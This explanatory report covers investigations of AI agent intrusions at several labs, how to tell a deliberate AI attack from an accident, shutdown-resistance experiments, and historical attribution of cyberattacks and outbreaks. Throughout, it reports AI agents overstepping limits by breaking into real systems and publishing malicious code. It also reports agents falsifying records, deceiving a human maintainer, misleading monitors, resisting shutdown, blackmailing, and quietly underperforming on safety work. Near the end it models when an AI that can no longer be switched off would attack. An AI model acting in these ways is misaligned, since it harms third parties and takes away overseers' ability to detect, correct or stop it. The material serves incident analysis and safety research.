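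Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. This worked, and it kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes the reconstruction in detail.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. The delay mattered less in this case because the company had already cut off the agents. If defenders need the analysis to decide which machines to disconnect, every hour spent trying to get past a filter delays the response by an hour.

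Defenders against a misaligned AI would have another reason to prepare. Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it, so it couldn't have known whether a hosted model it asked for help was the same one. A misaligned model that agrees to help could give investigators a false account, whereas a filter's refusal only delays them.

The work was also difficult for METR's investigators, even though they had over a thousand unredacted transcripts, about $400,000 worth of free computing credits and cooperative staff at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and they revised their findings substantially after each return visit.

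### Faster and slower cases

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with several models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the real internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

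The activity took place between July 25 and 28. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, the team had ended every run and isolated the machines. The team responded quickly, but detection took about three days. AISI notes that general security monitoring caught the activity after the fact, and that a monitor built to watch the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked it sooner.

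In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused to accept it. If the maintainer had accepted it on July 25, people could have been installing the code for three days before AISI knew anything about it, and a one-hour response on July 28 wouldn't have helped them. The maintainer's check protected them, and it didn't depend on AISI noticing the agent. AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

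OpenAI's agents also used a public wiki in May and June. The public learned of this on September 4, between 96 and 126 days after the activity began, depending on when in May it started. This is only an upper limit on the detection time, since somebody may have recognised the activity long before then. Anybody can read a public wiki, so the activity was probably visible from the beginning.

| Case | Activity began | Recognition | Detection time | Response time |
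|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before it took the service offline | May 12 | July 5 | 54 days | Same day, but agents were back online by July 8 |
| OpenAI, after the agents returned | July 8 | July 19 | 11.5 days | 5.5 hours to start stopping the test |
| Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 13 | Under 58 hours, including the response | Included in the detection figure |
| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | About 3 days | Within an hour |
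| Public wiki | May | By September 4 | At most 126 days | Not known |

Anthropic's three intrusions add to the number of cases, but a count doesn't show how long each one went unnoticed, so they can't be timed in the same way.

Averaging these figures would be a mistake. They come from a handful of organisations that are unusually good at computer security and chose to publish what happened. They also include only cases that somebody found. AISI is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. OpenAI's investigators found that agents had written files to the shared service as early as April 20, three weeks before the first message.

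The cases suggest that time can be saved in detection. Staff could begin stopping a test within hours of deciding to, but detection took days or weeks. In OpenAI's case, much of that time passed after somebody had seen a sign.

### How long a careful attacker might last

Wijk and colleagues found plenty of deception by these agents, but in the cases they saw, it was aimed at the automated scorer that the agents expected to mark their work. Most of the agents weren't trying to hide from people. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified actions, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The examples were small, obvious trials. The investigators say more thorough falsification would be harder to spot, so they can't rule out having missed some.

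OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of falsified output in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, unless the monitors use a different record. If an agent can alter the record that a monitor reads, adding more monitors of the same kind won't shorten the detection time.

The agents also wrote openly about their plans in their chains of thought. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would have given more than a day's notice, but that estimate may not apply to an AI that keeps its intentions out of its written reasoning.

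OpenAI's three alerts all came from conspicuous side effects: scanning on June 27, an overloaded service on July 5, and odd account activity on July 19. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would have tried to avoid all three. Only the team in May noticed the messages themselves, and its discovery didn't lead to a response.

But to stay hidden, the group would have had to give up much of its open cooperation, or trust all 1,200 members to be discreet. The agents made progress by sharing tools and results on a board that any newcomer could find. Wijk and colleagues think that even long-lived agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the same milestones alone.

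A careful attacker would therefore be slower as well as quieter. This would give defenders more time before irreversible harm, but it may not be enough. At Hugging Face, the agents went from one process to administrator access in less than 13 hours. If caution had made them ten times slower, that stage would still have taken under five and a half days, less than half the time OpenAI took to notice them after July 8.

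AISI's case is also a reason not to assume that agents will keep ignoring people. One agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and it stresses that the test conditions were unusual. Even so, the agent was trying to mislead a human reviewer without having been told to.

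### Was this the last clear warning?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's three investigators, thinks this might be the "clearest warning shot" we ever get, a phrase from the title of the closing part of her interview with Dwarkesh Patel. She argues that the agents could easily have covered their tracks better if they had been concerned with human investigators instead of a scorer. Future agents may be concerned with investigators, and companies may patch the visible problems without fixing their causes.

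Six months before the incident, researchers had documented single agents cheating, for example by editing a test so that it passed. Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from that kind of cheating to a full AI takeover. In late August she predicted that within six months leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She wasn't predicting a takeover by then, but she fears that such an operation could go on to compromise the company's monitoring and recruit newer models while the company handed more and more of its work to them.

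Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new, and that the better question is why this one caught people's attention. Schneier asks how it differs from the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped from a lab.

A sceptic could point to several details of the test. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack and had turned off safeguards that its products normally have. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its usual product settings could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same test.

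That last result is more encouraging about products than about the setting where the incident happened. The incident was caused mainly by an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. If a misaligned AI appears, it may well appear first as a model like that, while its developers are still testing it with the safeguards off. AISI's case makes it harder to blame a single unlucky setup, because it involved another organisation and mostly another company's model, although the safeguards were off there too.

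Cotra is probably right that a more careful group of agents would give a less obvious warning. Calling this the last warning is a stronger claim, because defenders are improving too, and OpenAI now reads much more of what its agents write. This warning also became clear mainly in retrospect. The people who saw parts of it in May and June thought it was tolerable, and if the sceptics are right that agents often cheat like this, the next team to see such messages will have even more reason to carry on.

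## How to tell a deliberate AI attack from an accident

People who catch an AI doing something forbidden need to know why, because the reason affects what will stop it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was only trying to make the system faster, a filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter.

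### Four explanations for the same act

Suppose the unexplained charge in the freight company's accounts turns out to be rent for 40 outside servers that nobody approved. A script may have ordered them by mistake, which would be a *malfunction*. The agent may have taken a *forbidden shortcut*, renting them because it was struggling to keep the company's systems fast enough. A *person may be directing the agent*, such as an employee who wants free computing power. Or the agent may be carrying out a *deliberate attack* and have rented the servers to run copies of itself.

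| | Malfunction | Forbidden shortcut | Person directing the AI | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Whatever the fault touches | Whatever helps finish the task | Whatever that person wants | Whatever makes the AI more powerful or harder to stop |
| Persistence | Repeats one action, or stops when blocked | Tries other routes until it finishes or gives up | Lasts as long as the person can send instructions | Tries other routes, or waits and resumes |
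| Concealment | None | From whoever marks the work | Hides the person's involvement | From anyone who could stop it |
| When the task is removed | No change, unless the task triggered the fault | Stops | Continues if the instructions do | Continues, or finds a new excuse |

Someone outside the company can direct its agent. In 2025, security testers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant give away a user's sensitive information. Investigators therefore have to look at everything the agent read, including web pages and emails.

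Removing the task is probably the most useful test for telling a shortcut from an attack. Say the freight company has narrowed the explanation to those two and puts the chance of an attack at 10%. It tells the agent that speed no longer matters. The company guesses that an agent that took a shortcut would return the servers 90% of the time, and that an attacker would return them 30% of the time to look innocent. If the agent keeps the servers, the chance of an attack rises to 44%. If it returns them, the chance falls to about 4%, which may still be too high for the company to stop watching.

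Researchers classify these cases differently. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* counts a harmful act as misalignment if the AI knew it was going against what its user wanted, and as a mistake if it didn't. A shortcut the AI knows its user wouldn't want therefore counts as misalignment, even though it is not a deliberate attack. METR (2026) separately rates how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits (overreach) and what it did to avoid detection (deceptiveness). According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

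To tell a deliberate attack from an accident, investigators can preserve the records, check that they are genuine, read the AI's reasoning, rerun the case with one condition changed, and compare the AI with other models, but each step can mislead them.

### Keeping the records and checking them

Investigators need at least the full transcript of what the AI read, wrote and did, and a copy of the files it was working on. To rerun the case, they also need the model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model that had done most of it. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. Disabling a dangerous model was a reasonable way to contain it, but it also prevented investigators from rerunning the case, which was the best test of why the model had acted as it did. METR wants outside investigators to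 be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

Investigators can also miss records without knowing it. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

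Records can also be false, as parts of some transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were. An investigator can look for fakes by comparing two separate records. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. A mismatch would suggest that something was missing or altered, but a match proves little if the agent could change both records.

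A faked record also doesn't prove that an AI was hiding from people. These agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, which didn't read their transcripts.

### Reading the AI's reasoning

When Anthropic announced its first three incidents, it said they were closer to operational failures than to misalignment. All three happened in exercises where a configuration error had left Claude connected to the internet, although Claude had been told it had no access. Claude often wrote that the systems it was attacking were part of a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence that Claude believed they were.

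Anthropic has since changed its mind, mainly because of the most serious incident, in which Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository and used a credential it obtained that way to enter a security company's database. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, but during the incident Mythos 5 had clearly said so only about 1% of the time.

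Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the software, it almost never did. It was about twice as likely to admit possible harm when promised that nobody would read the answer.

This doesn't prove that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic attributes the behavior to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew it was being misleading. Tools that examine the model's internal activity hinted at doubts it hadn't written down, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

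A model's reasoning can mislead an AI monitor as well as a person. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads what models write as they work. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as their AI reader, but it often sided with the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack, so they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Investigators should use a model that wasn't involved and have people check a sample of its work.

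### Rerunning the case with one thing changed

An AI's actions in a rerun can reveal more than its explanations. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to its plan and added stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model then said that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the added evidence. Only an unmistakable statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation seems to have had little effect on its actions.

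Reruns can also show that an AI's good behaviour was luck. In another incident, an internal Anthropic model broke into several systems, recognised the name of a real company and stopped, as if correcting an honest mistake. But when Anthropic restarted it from the moment of recognition, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. With just ten reruns, investigators would have had a 57% chance of never seeing it back off.

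The same model's assigned target shut down partway through the exercise, leaving it with nothing legitimate to attack. Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it found the target gone, with instructions changed to let it end a broken task without penalty, and it quit within four turns every time. This is what we would expect if the model had been taking a forbidden shortcut to complete its task. An AI that wanted access for its own purposes would have had a reason to stay.

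An investigator can also test for concealment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how Kimi K2 Thinking was asked to add a checking tool to code that was full of old errors. In 13% of runs, it found a way to submit its work without fixing them. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, which suggests it was avoiding the work. The researchers then let it choose how thoroughly a reviewer would look at the result. It didn't choose the narrower review more often after cheating, so they found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They add that the model may have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

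The main weakness of all these reruns is that a deliberate attacker has every reason to behave well if it notices it is in one. Reruns that start midway have the further problem that the transcript already contains bad behaviour, which a model may simply continue. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the limits of its task immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

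### Comparing the AI with other models

If many models misbehave in the same situation, the situation is probably the cause, but if only one does, the cause is more likely to be that model. AISI ran its hacking challenge 43 times with Mythos 5 and 35 times with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its figures imply that agents took unauthorised actions in nine of the Mythos 5 runs and one of the Sol runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs.

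In Anthropic's recreation of its worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This supports the view that Mythos 5 was unusually reckless, but the newer models' rate is too high to blame the behavior on one model. The newer models took the harmful action only after saying the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the result may not predict what they would do to real systems.

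Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks if one company trained them in similar ways, because they could share a flaw. An AI therefore shouldn't be cleared of suspicion just because closely related models do the same thing.

### The dispute over shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the fullest version of the experiment, which covered 13 models. Each model had maths problems to solve, and partway through it learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

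The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task, but in only 2% when told that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* offers a simpler explanation for the shutdown resistance that looked to many people like a machine trying to survive. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main job, and that it sometimes treated the shutdown notice as part of the puzzle. Once they made clear that shutdown came first, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting. The models also always complied when asked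 to shut down only after finishing the problems.

Thorstad mentions that the resistance also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model that cared about surviving should have resisted harder.

Palisade's researchers agree that the models were largely trying to complete the task, and say they never claimed otherwise. But they point out that somebody who searches long enough can find wording that removes almost any single behaviour, so the success of one wording doesn't explain much. They didn't have to search long for the resistance, which appeared in roughly the second set-up they tried. The three models DeepMind tested also didn't include Grok 4, whose resistance had been the hardest to remove by changing the instructions.

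Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. Some had always expected AIs to resist shutdown for the sake of a task, because almost any task is easier to finish if nobody switches the AI off. DeepMind's investigators worry less about an aim that people set and can override with a sentence than about one that an AI carries from task to task. DeepMind has the better evidence about motive. But an AI that resists shutdown to finish its work is still running, and people who need to stop it in an emergency may not have written the right sentence beforehand.

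Thorstad gives other reasons not to conclude much about catastrophe from this experiment. It was a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and apart from one model, clear instructions removed most of the resistance. Similar doubts apply to well-known tests in which models blackmailed people who planned to delete them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18% when researchers removed a line telling it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals.

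In a later University of California study, reported by Fortune (2026), models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that other models existed in the scenario. Wanting to finish a task doesn't obviously explain this behavior. The researchers suggest that the models may have been imitating human loyalty, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

Summerfield and colleagues (2025) warn in *Lessons from a Chimp* against reading too much into striking examples. In the 1970s, researchers who taught apes to sign took some memorable exchanges as evidence of language. Recordings of a chimpanzee named Nim later showed that he was often copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues see the same risk in research on AI scheming, which they think relies too heavily on anecdotes and on words that assume human motives. They want researchers to state in advance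 how a scheming AI and an innocent one would each behave, and then run controlled comparisons.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) adds that scheming tests may show behaviour that doesn't occur in real settings. The 2026 incidents partly answer that objection because the agents attacked real systems, although they did so during hacking tests.

### Did the agents that attacked Hugging Face go rogue?

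Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Ninety-seven cited an interest in the test's automated scorer, which was the main reason for about 60. For roughly 30, the main reason was to get solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

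The case that the agents weren't rogue is that they were trying to pass a test and seldom tried to deceive people. Many also volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, to learn something useful to the others, which an AI trying to survive wouldn't do. Some also observed limits. One agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another objected that this would be social engineering.

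One reason to call the agents "rogue" is that they often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but very few stopped because of this. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Many agents also worked to increase what the whole group could do when it didn't help with their own tasks. Two-thirds of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. A simple shortcut wouldn't require this, and collecting access for general use is part of what an attacker would do.

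The cooperation may have an innocent explanation. An OpenAI researcher said that the agents had learned in training to work with other agents in some situations, and they may have taken messages on the board as instructions. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour developed or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

The best explanation of the attack is still that the model was taking a forbidden shortcut on the test, because its choice of targets and its deception mostly helped it do well there. On METR's scales, the attack involved a lot of overreach and little deception of people. The motive should affect how OpenAI retrains the model, but Hugging Face had to respond to the same intrusion regardless.

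AISI's incident is harder to judge because the agent tried to deceive the software maintainer and considered adopting a new identity after somebody challenged it. AISI thinks the agent was trying to solve its assigned challenge. In some runs, an error in the instructions led agents to believe no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed.

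AISI's evidence is mixed so far on whether the agent, Mythos 5, knew it was acting in the real world. If it knew the maintainer was real, it was willing to deceive someone to finish a task, but it may have thought it was lying to a character in an exercise. Anthropic's reruns suggest that it might have acted the same way in either case.

### Worse work on safety research

An AI could also do harm by quietly doing poor work, which is harder to spot than a break-in. Suppose a company suspects its model does worse on safety research than on other research. It gives the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completes 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version, while an older model does equally well on both.

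A rerun with one condition changed, then a comparison between models, would make a malfunction unrelated to the subject of the work an unlikely explanation. These tests wouldn't reveal the motive. The model might object to some of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, and do them badly instead of refusing openly. But an AI that wanted to keep people from controlling it would also do worse safety research and not mention it.

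A monitor that reads one task at a time could easily miss the problem, because a failed attempt at a hard task can look the same whether or not the model tried. If the graded items were independent, the company would need about 490 of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% at the usual significance level.

### Accidents that look like attacks

Large failures raise suspicion of an attack even when they are accidents. When CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of computers on 19 July 2024, many people first suspected a cyberattack. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Spain's grid operator said the next day that it had found no intrusion into its control systems, but the prime minister declined to rule anything out and a judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage.

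| Failure | First public denial of an attack | Detailed official explanation |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage | Under 6 hours, from the company | 18 days |
| Iberian blackout | 1 day, from the grid operator about its own systems | 50 days |

CrowdStrike's software had tried to read a 21st input when it had only 20. In its report, the Spanish government blamed a voltage rise that the grid and its power plants had failed to control, and found no evidence of a cyberattack.

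CrowdStrike could answer quickly because it had sent out an update just before the computers began to crash. In Spain, investigators had to collect data from many companies. An organisation can make its accidents easier to identify by keeping a dated list of every change to its systems, stored where its AI agents can't edit it. The list isn't conclusive, because an attacker could wait to act until just after a risky update, so that engineers blame the update.

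The freight company took three days to rule out an accident and stopped its agent on day 65. If it had waited 18 days for an explanation, as CrowdStrike's customers did, it would have stopped the agent on day 80, ten days before a point of no return on day 90. A 50-day wait would have ended on day 112, 22 days after that point.

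## How long it takes to establish who attacked

The freight company ruled out an accident on day 53 and needed seven more days to identify its agent. Real investigators have usually taken longer. Governments have needed months to name the hackers behind major cyberattacks and years to name the source of a disease outbreak, and they still can't name the source of some outbreaks.

### From a machine to a culprit

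In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin (2016) distinguishes the machine an attack came from, the person who operated it, and the party ultimately responsible. The machine's owner may not know that someone else is using it, and that person may work for a government or a gang, or act alone. Lin points out that naming the responsible party raises legal and political questions as well as factual ones.

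Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe an investigation as moving up through three levels. Investigators ask how the break-in worked at the tactical level, what the whole operation looked like at the operational level, and who was responsible and why at the strategic level. The files on a hacked computer may show exactly how the intruder got in, but they rarely show a motive, so investigators become less certain as they move from the tactical level to the strategic level.

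Human attackers make mistakes that help investigators identify them. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike started with a hacker's online nickname, found a real name in registration data, and then found the man's photo album. The pictures led to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. In another case, US prosecutors noticed that a group's servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time.

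Governments can also use intercepted calls and informants. After the Moonlight Maze intrusions of the late 1990s, American investigators checked old satellite pictures for new communications equipment on suspected buildings. Rid and Buchanan warn that less time means worse attribution, and that in a crisis politicians may have to decide before investigators are ready. How long attribution takes therefore depends partly on how sure decision-makers want to be.

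### Three cyberattacks

Russian spies got into the software company SolarWinds as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a review by Congress's auditors. They hid a back door in updates that nearly 18,000 customers received. In late November 2020, the security company FireEye, one of the victims, investigated an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone, which is common when a popular new model comes out. More than 100 of its staff then worked on the case almost around the clock.

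On 13 December 2020, FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) made the campaign public but gave the attacker only a neutral label, UNC2452. Three weeks later, US agencies called the attacker "likely Russian in origin" in CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021). This contradicted President Trump, who had suggested it might be China, as Sebenius (2021) reported in *Intelligence officials blame Russia for major hack that targeted U.S. government*. In April 2021, the White House named Russia's foreign intelligence service as the attacker with "high confidence", according to FCW's *White House sanctions Russia over SolarWinds campaign, election interference* (2021), and expelled ten Russian intelligence officers. FireEye's researchers didn't merge UNC2452 with a known group, APT29, until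 May 2022.

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, through updates to a Ukrainian tax program that hackers had first tampered with in April. It looked like ransomware, but within about a day researchers saw that paying the ransom couldn't bring the files back. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia on 1 July, and Britain and the United States did so in February 2018.

The third attack, known as Olympic Destroyer, knocked out computers during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang on 9 February 2018. Parts of the program resembled the work of North Korean hackers, and others resembled Chinese tools. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) reports that the attackers also used North Korean internet addresses. In March, the security company Kaspersky showed that the best clue, a hidden record of the tools used to build the program,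 was forged. The record matched North Korean malware exactly but didn't fit the program it was in. The US Justice Department charged Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020.

### Four outbreaks

In September 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home in a county election. They made 751 people ill. Health officials considered sabotage but found no motive and no claim of responsibility, so they blamed food handlers. A congressman publicly accused the group in February 1985, with little effect. In September 1985, the guru fell out with his senior aides and accused them of the attack. Investigators then found the same strain in the commune's laboratory.

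In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Local pathologists recognised anthrax about eight days later, but the government blamed contaminated meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson found that story plausible in the 1980s. President Boris Yeltsin conceded in 1992 that the military was responsible. In 1994, Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day. They had help from two pathologists who had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB.

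Somebody posted the first anthrax letters in the United States on 18 September 2001, and doctors diagnosed the first victim on 4 October. Officials suggested a natural source until investigators found more spores and then a letter. Five people died. The authorities spent years investigating the wrong scientist, who later received a $5.8 million settlement. In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist who had died by suicide the week before. Its scientists had compared rare mutations in the posted spores with more than 1,000 laboratory samples and traced them to a flask in his charge. But more than 100 people had access to the material, and a National Research Council panel concluded in 2011 that the science alone couldn't settle where the spores came from.

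Doctors in Wuhan noticed COVID-19 in December 2019. By August 2021, US intelligence agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, but they disagreed about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory accident. A World Health Organization expert group said in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that it couldn't rule out a laboratory origin without data that China hadn't shared.

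In the table, the first interval starts with the earliest known break-in, release or infection. The other two start when somebody noticed.

| Case | Time to notice | Time to settle whether it was deliberate | Time to name the source publicly | What broke the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | About 22 months | None | 6 weeks for "likely Russian", 20 weeks for the agency | An alert about a second phone |
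| NotPetya | 74 days | None, but a day to see that it wasn't ordinary ransomware | 4 days (Ukraine), 33 weeks (US and Britain) | The tampered tax program |
| Olympic Destroyer | About 2 months | 2 days | 2 years 8 months | A forged clue that didn't fit |
| Salad bars, Oregon | 8 days | 1 year | 1 year | The guru accused his own aides |
| Sverdlovsk | 8 days | 13 years | 13 years | A change of government, then a map of the victims |
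| Anthrax letters | 16 days | 8 days | 6 years 10 months | Rare mutations in the spores |
| COVID-19 | Weeks | 20 months to rule out a weapon | Unknown after nearly 7 years | Nothing yet |

If the freight company had waited as long to identify the attacker as the US government did after SolarWinds, it would have stopped its agent after day 190. These cases are famous, though, some of them because the attacker was hard to identify. Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and that, contrary to common belief, investigators have found the source of much of the significant cyber activity.

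The break-ins went unnoticed for longer than the outbreaks, but investigators could usually name a source sooner. A hacked computer can hold records of what the intruder did if its owner saves them, though GAO found that some agencies had saved too little after SolarWinds. After an outbreak, investigators have to work out where the sick people had been. In Oregon and Sverdlovsk, the truth came out only after insiders talked.

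### Why governments know before they say

The public dates also overstate how long investigators needed. The *Washington Post* reported that the CIA had concluded with high confidence by November 2017 that Russian military intelligence was behind NotPetya, three months before the White House said so. The gap was far wider for Olympic Destroyer. Unnamed US officials blamed the Russians in the same newspaper 15 days after the ceremony, and the formal charges came more than two and a half years later.

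Publishing evidence can expose an informant or an intercepted phone line, so officials tend to wait or to give few details. But outsiders may not believe an accusation with little evidence. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, where many experts doubted that North Korea was responsible until the FBI released more evidence. A government may also prefer silence if it has no good response. Syria probably knew that Israel had bombed its unfinished nuclear facility, but it didn't immediately blame Israel or even acknowledge the bombing.

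Rid and Buchanan want governments to publish more, because details make an accusation more credible, let outsiders improve the analysis and help other potential victims protect themselves. But publication also informs the attacker. After Kaspersky exposed one spying operation, its operators dismantled it within an hour. Another group moved its servers to Hong Kong and carried on. A misaligned AI with copies elsewhere might react even faster, so defenders have good reason to isolate the machines they know about before announcing what they have found.

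To calculate response time, the analyst should use the date when the decision-makers are sure enough to act. If a company can shut down its own agent, that is the private date. If the response needs a foreign government to disconnect its data centres, the date may be closer to the public one.

### Tracing engineered DNA to a laboratory

Machine learning can detect the habits of biologists who engineer DNA, such as which parts they favour and how they join them. The training data come mostly from Addgene, a nonprofit that stores and shares *plasmids*, small loops of DNA that laboratories use as tools.

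| Work | Right laboratory ranked first | Right laboratory in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt (2018) | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues (2020) | 70% | Not compared here |
| Winners of a public contest in 2020 | Just over 80% | About 95% |

The contest covered roughly 1,300 laboratories. Cutting that list to ten in an afternoon would greatly help investigators, who could then ask for freezer records and interview staff. Alley and colleagues also worked to make the model's confidence match how often it was right, so that investigators could weigh its answer against other evidence.

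However, these scores are for plasmids from laboratories in the model's training data. The model can't identify a laboratory that never shared its work, and nobody has shown that it would do as well on a complete engineered virus. A careful attacker could also copy another group's habits, much as the Olympic hackers copied North Korea's. Even a correct answer identifies only a laboratory, not a person, and in the anthrax case the FBI needed years to get from one to the other.

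The method also works only on engineered DNA. The Oregon poisoners used an ordinary strain from a commercial supplier, and the anthrax in the letters was a natural strain that many laboratories kept. An AI that designed a virus from scratch might have no recognisable style, or it might deliberately imitate someone else's.

### What doubt about the attacker does to strategy

Edwards and colleagues model the victim's decision as a game. Some attackers are *vulnerable*, meaning that blame would hurt them, and some are not. A victim that can't tell which kind it faces should blame its suspect only if it thinks the chance that the suspect is vulnerable is higher than:

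(C − n) ÷ (g + C)

C is the victim's loss from blaming a suspect that blame can't hurt, n is its loss from saying nothing, and g is its gain from blaming a vulnerable suspect. If C is 10, n is 2 and g is 6, the victim needs to be more than 50% sure that the suspect is vulnerable before blaming it. If public anger raises n from 2 to 6, the threshold falls to 25%, even with no new evidence about the attack.

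The attacker makes a similar calculation. If it is vulnerable and the victim is unsure, it attacks only when it thinks the chance that the victim knows enough to blame it is below G ÷ l, where G is its gain from attacking and l is its loss from blame. An AI that its developers can still switch off has a lot to lose. If its loss would be 20 times its gain, it should attack only if it puts that chance below 5%. Once it can survive without its developers, blame no longer hurts it, and in the model it always attacks.

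Edwards and colleagues find that better attribution alone rarely deters attackers, and that reducing what they gain or increasing what they lose usually works better. They also show that an outsider can break a peace between two countries by attacking one of them. If the victim wrongly blames the other country, that country may strike back.

Baliga and colleagues model cases with more suspects. In their model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the victim suspects it more and everyone else less, so the others can attack more safely. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, intruders got into Pentagon networks by way of Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

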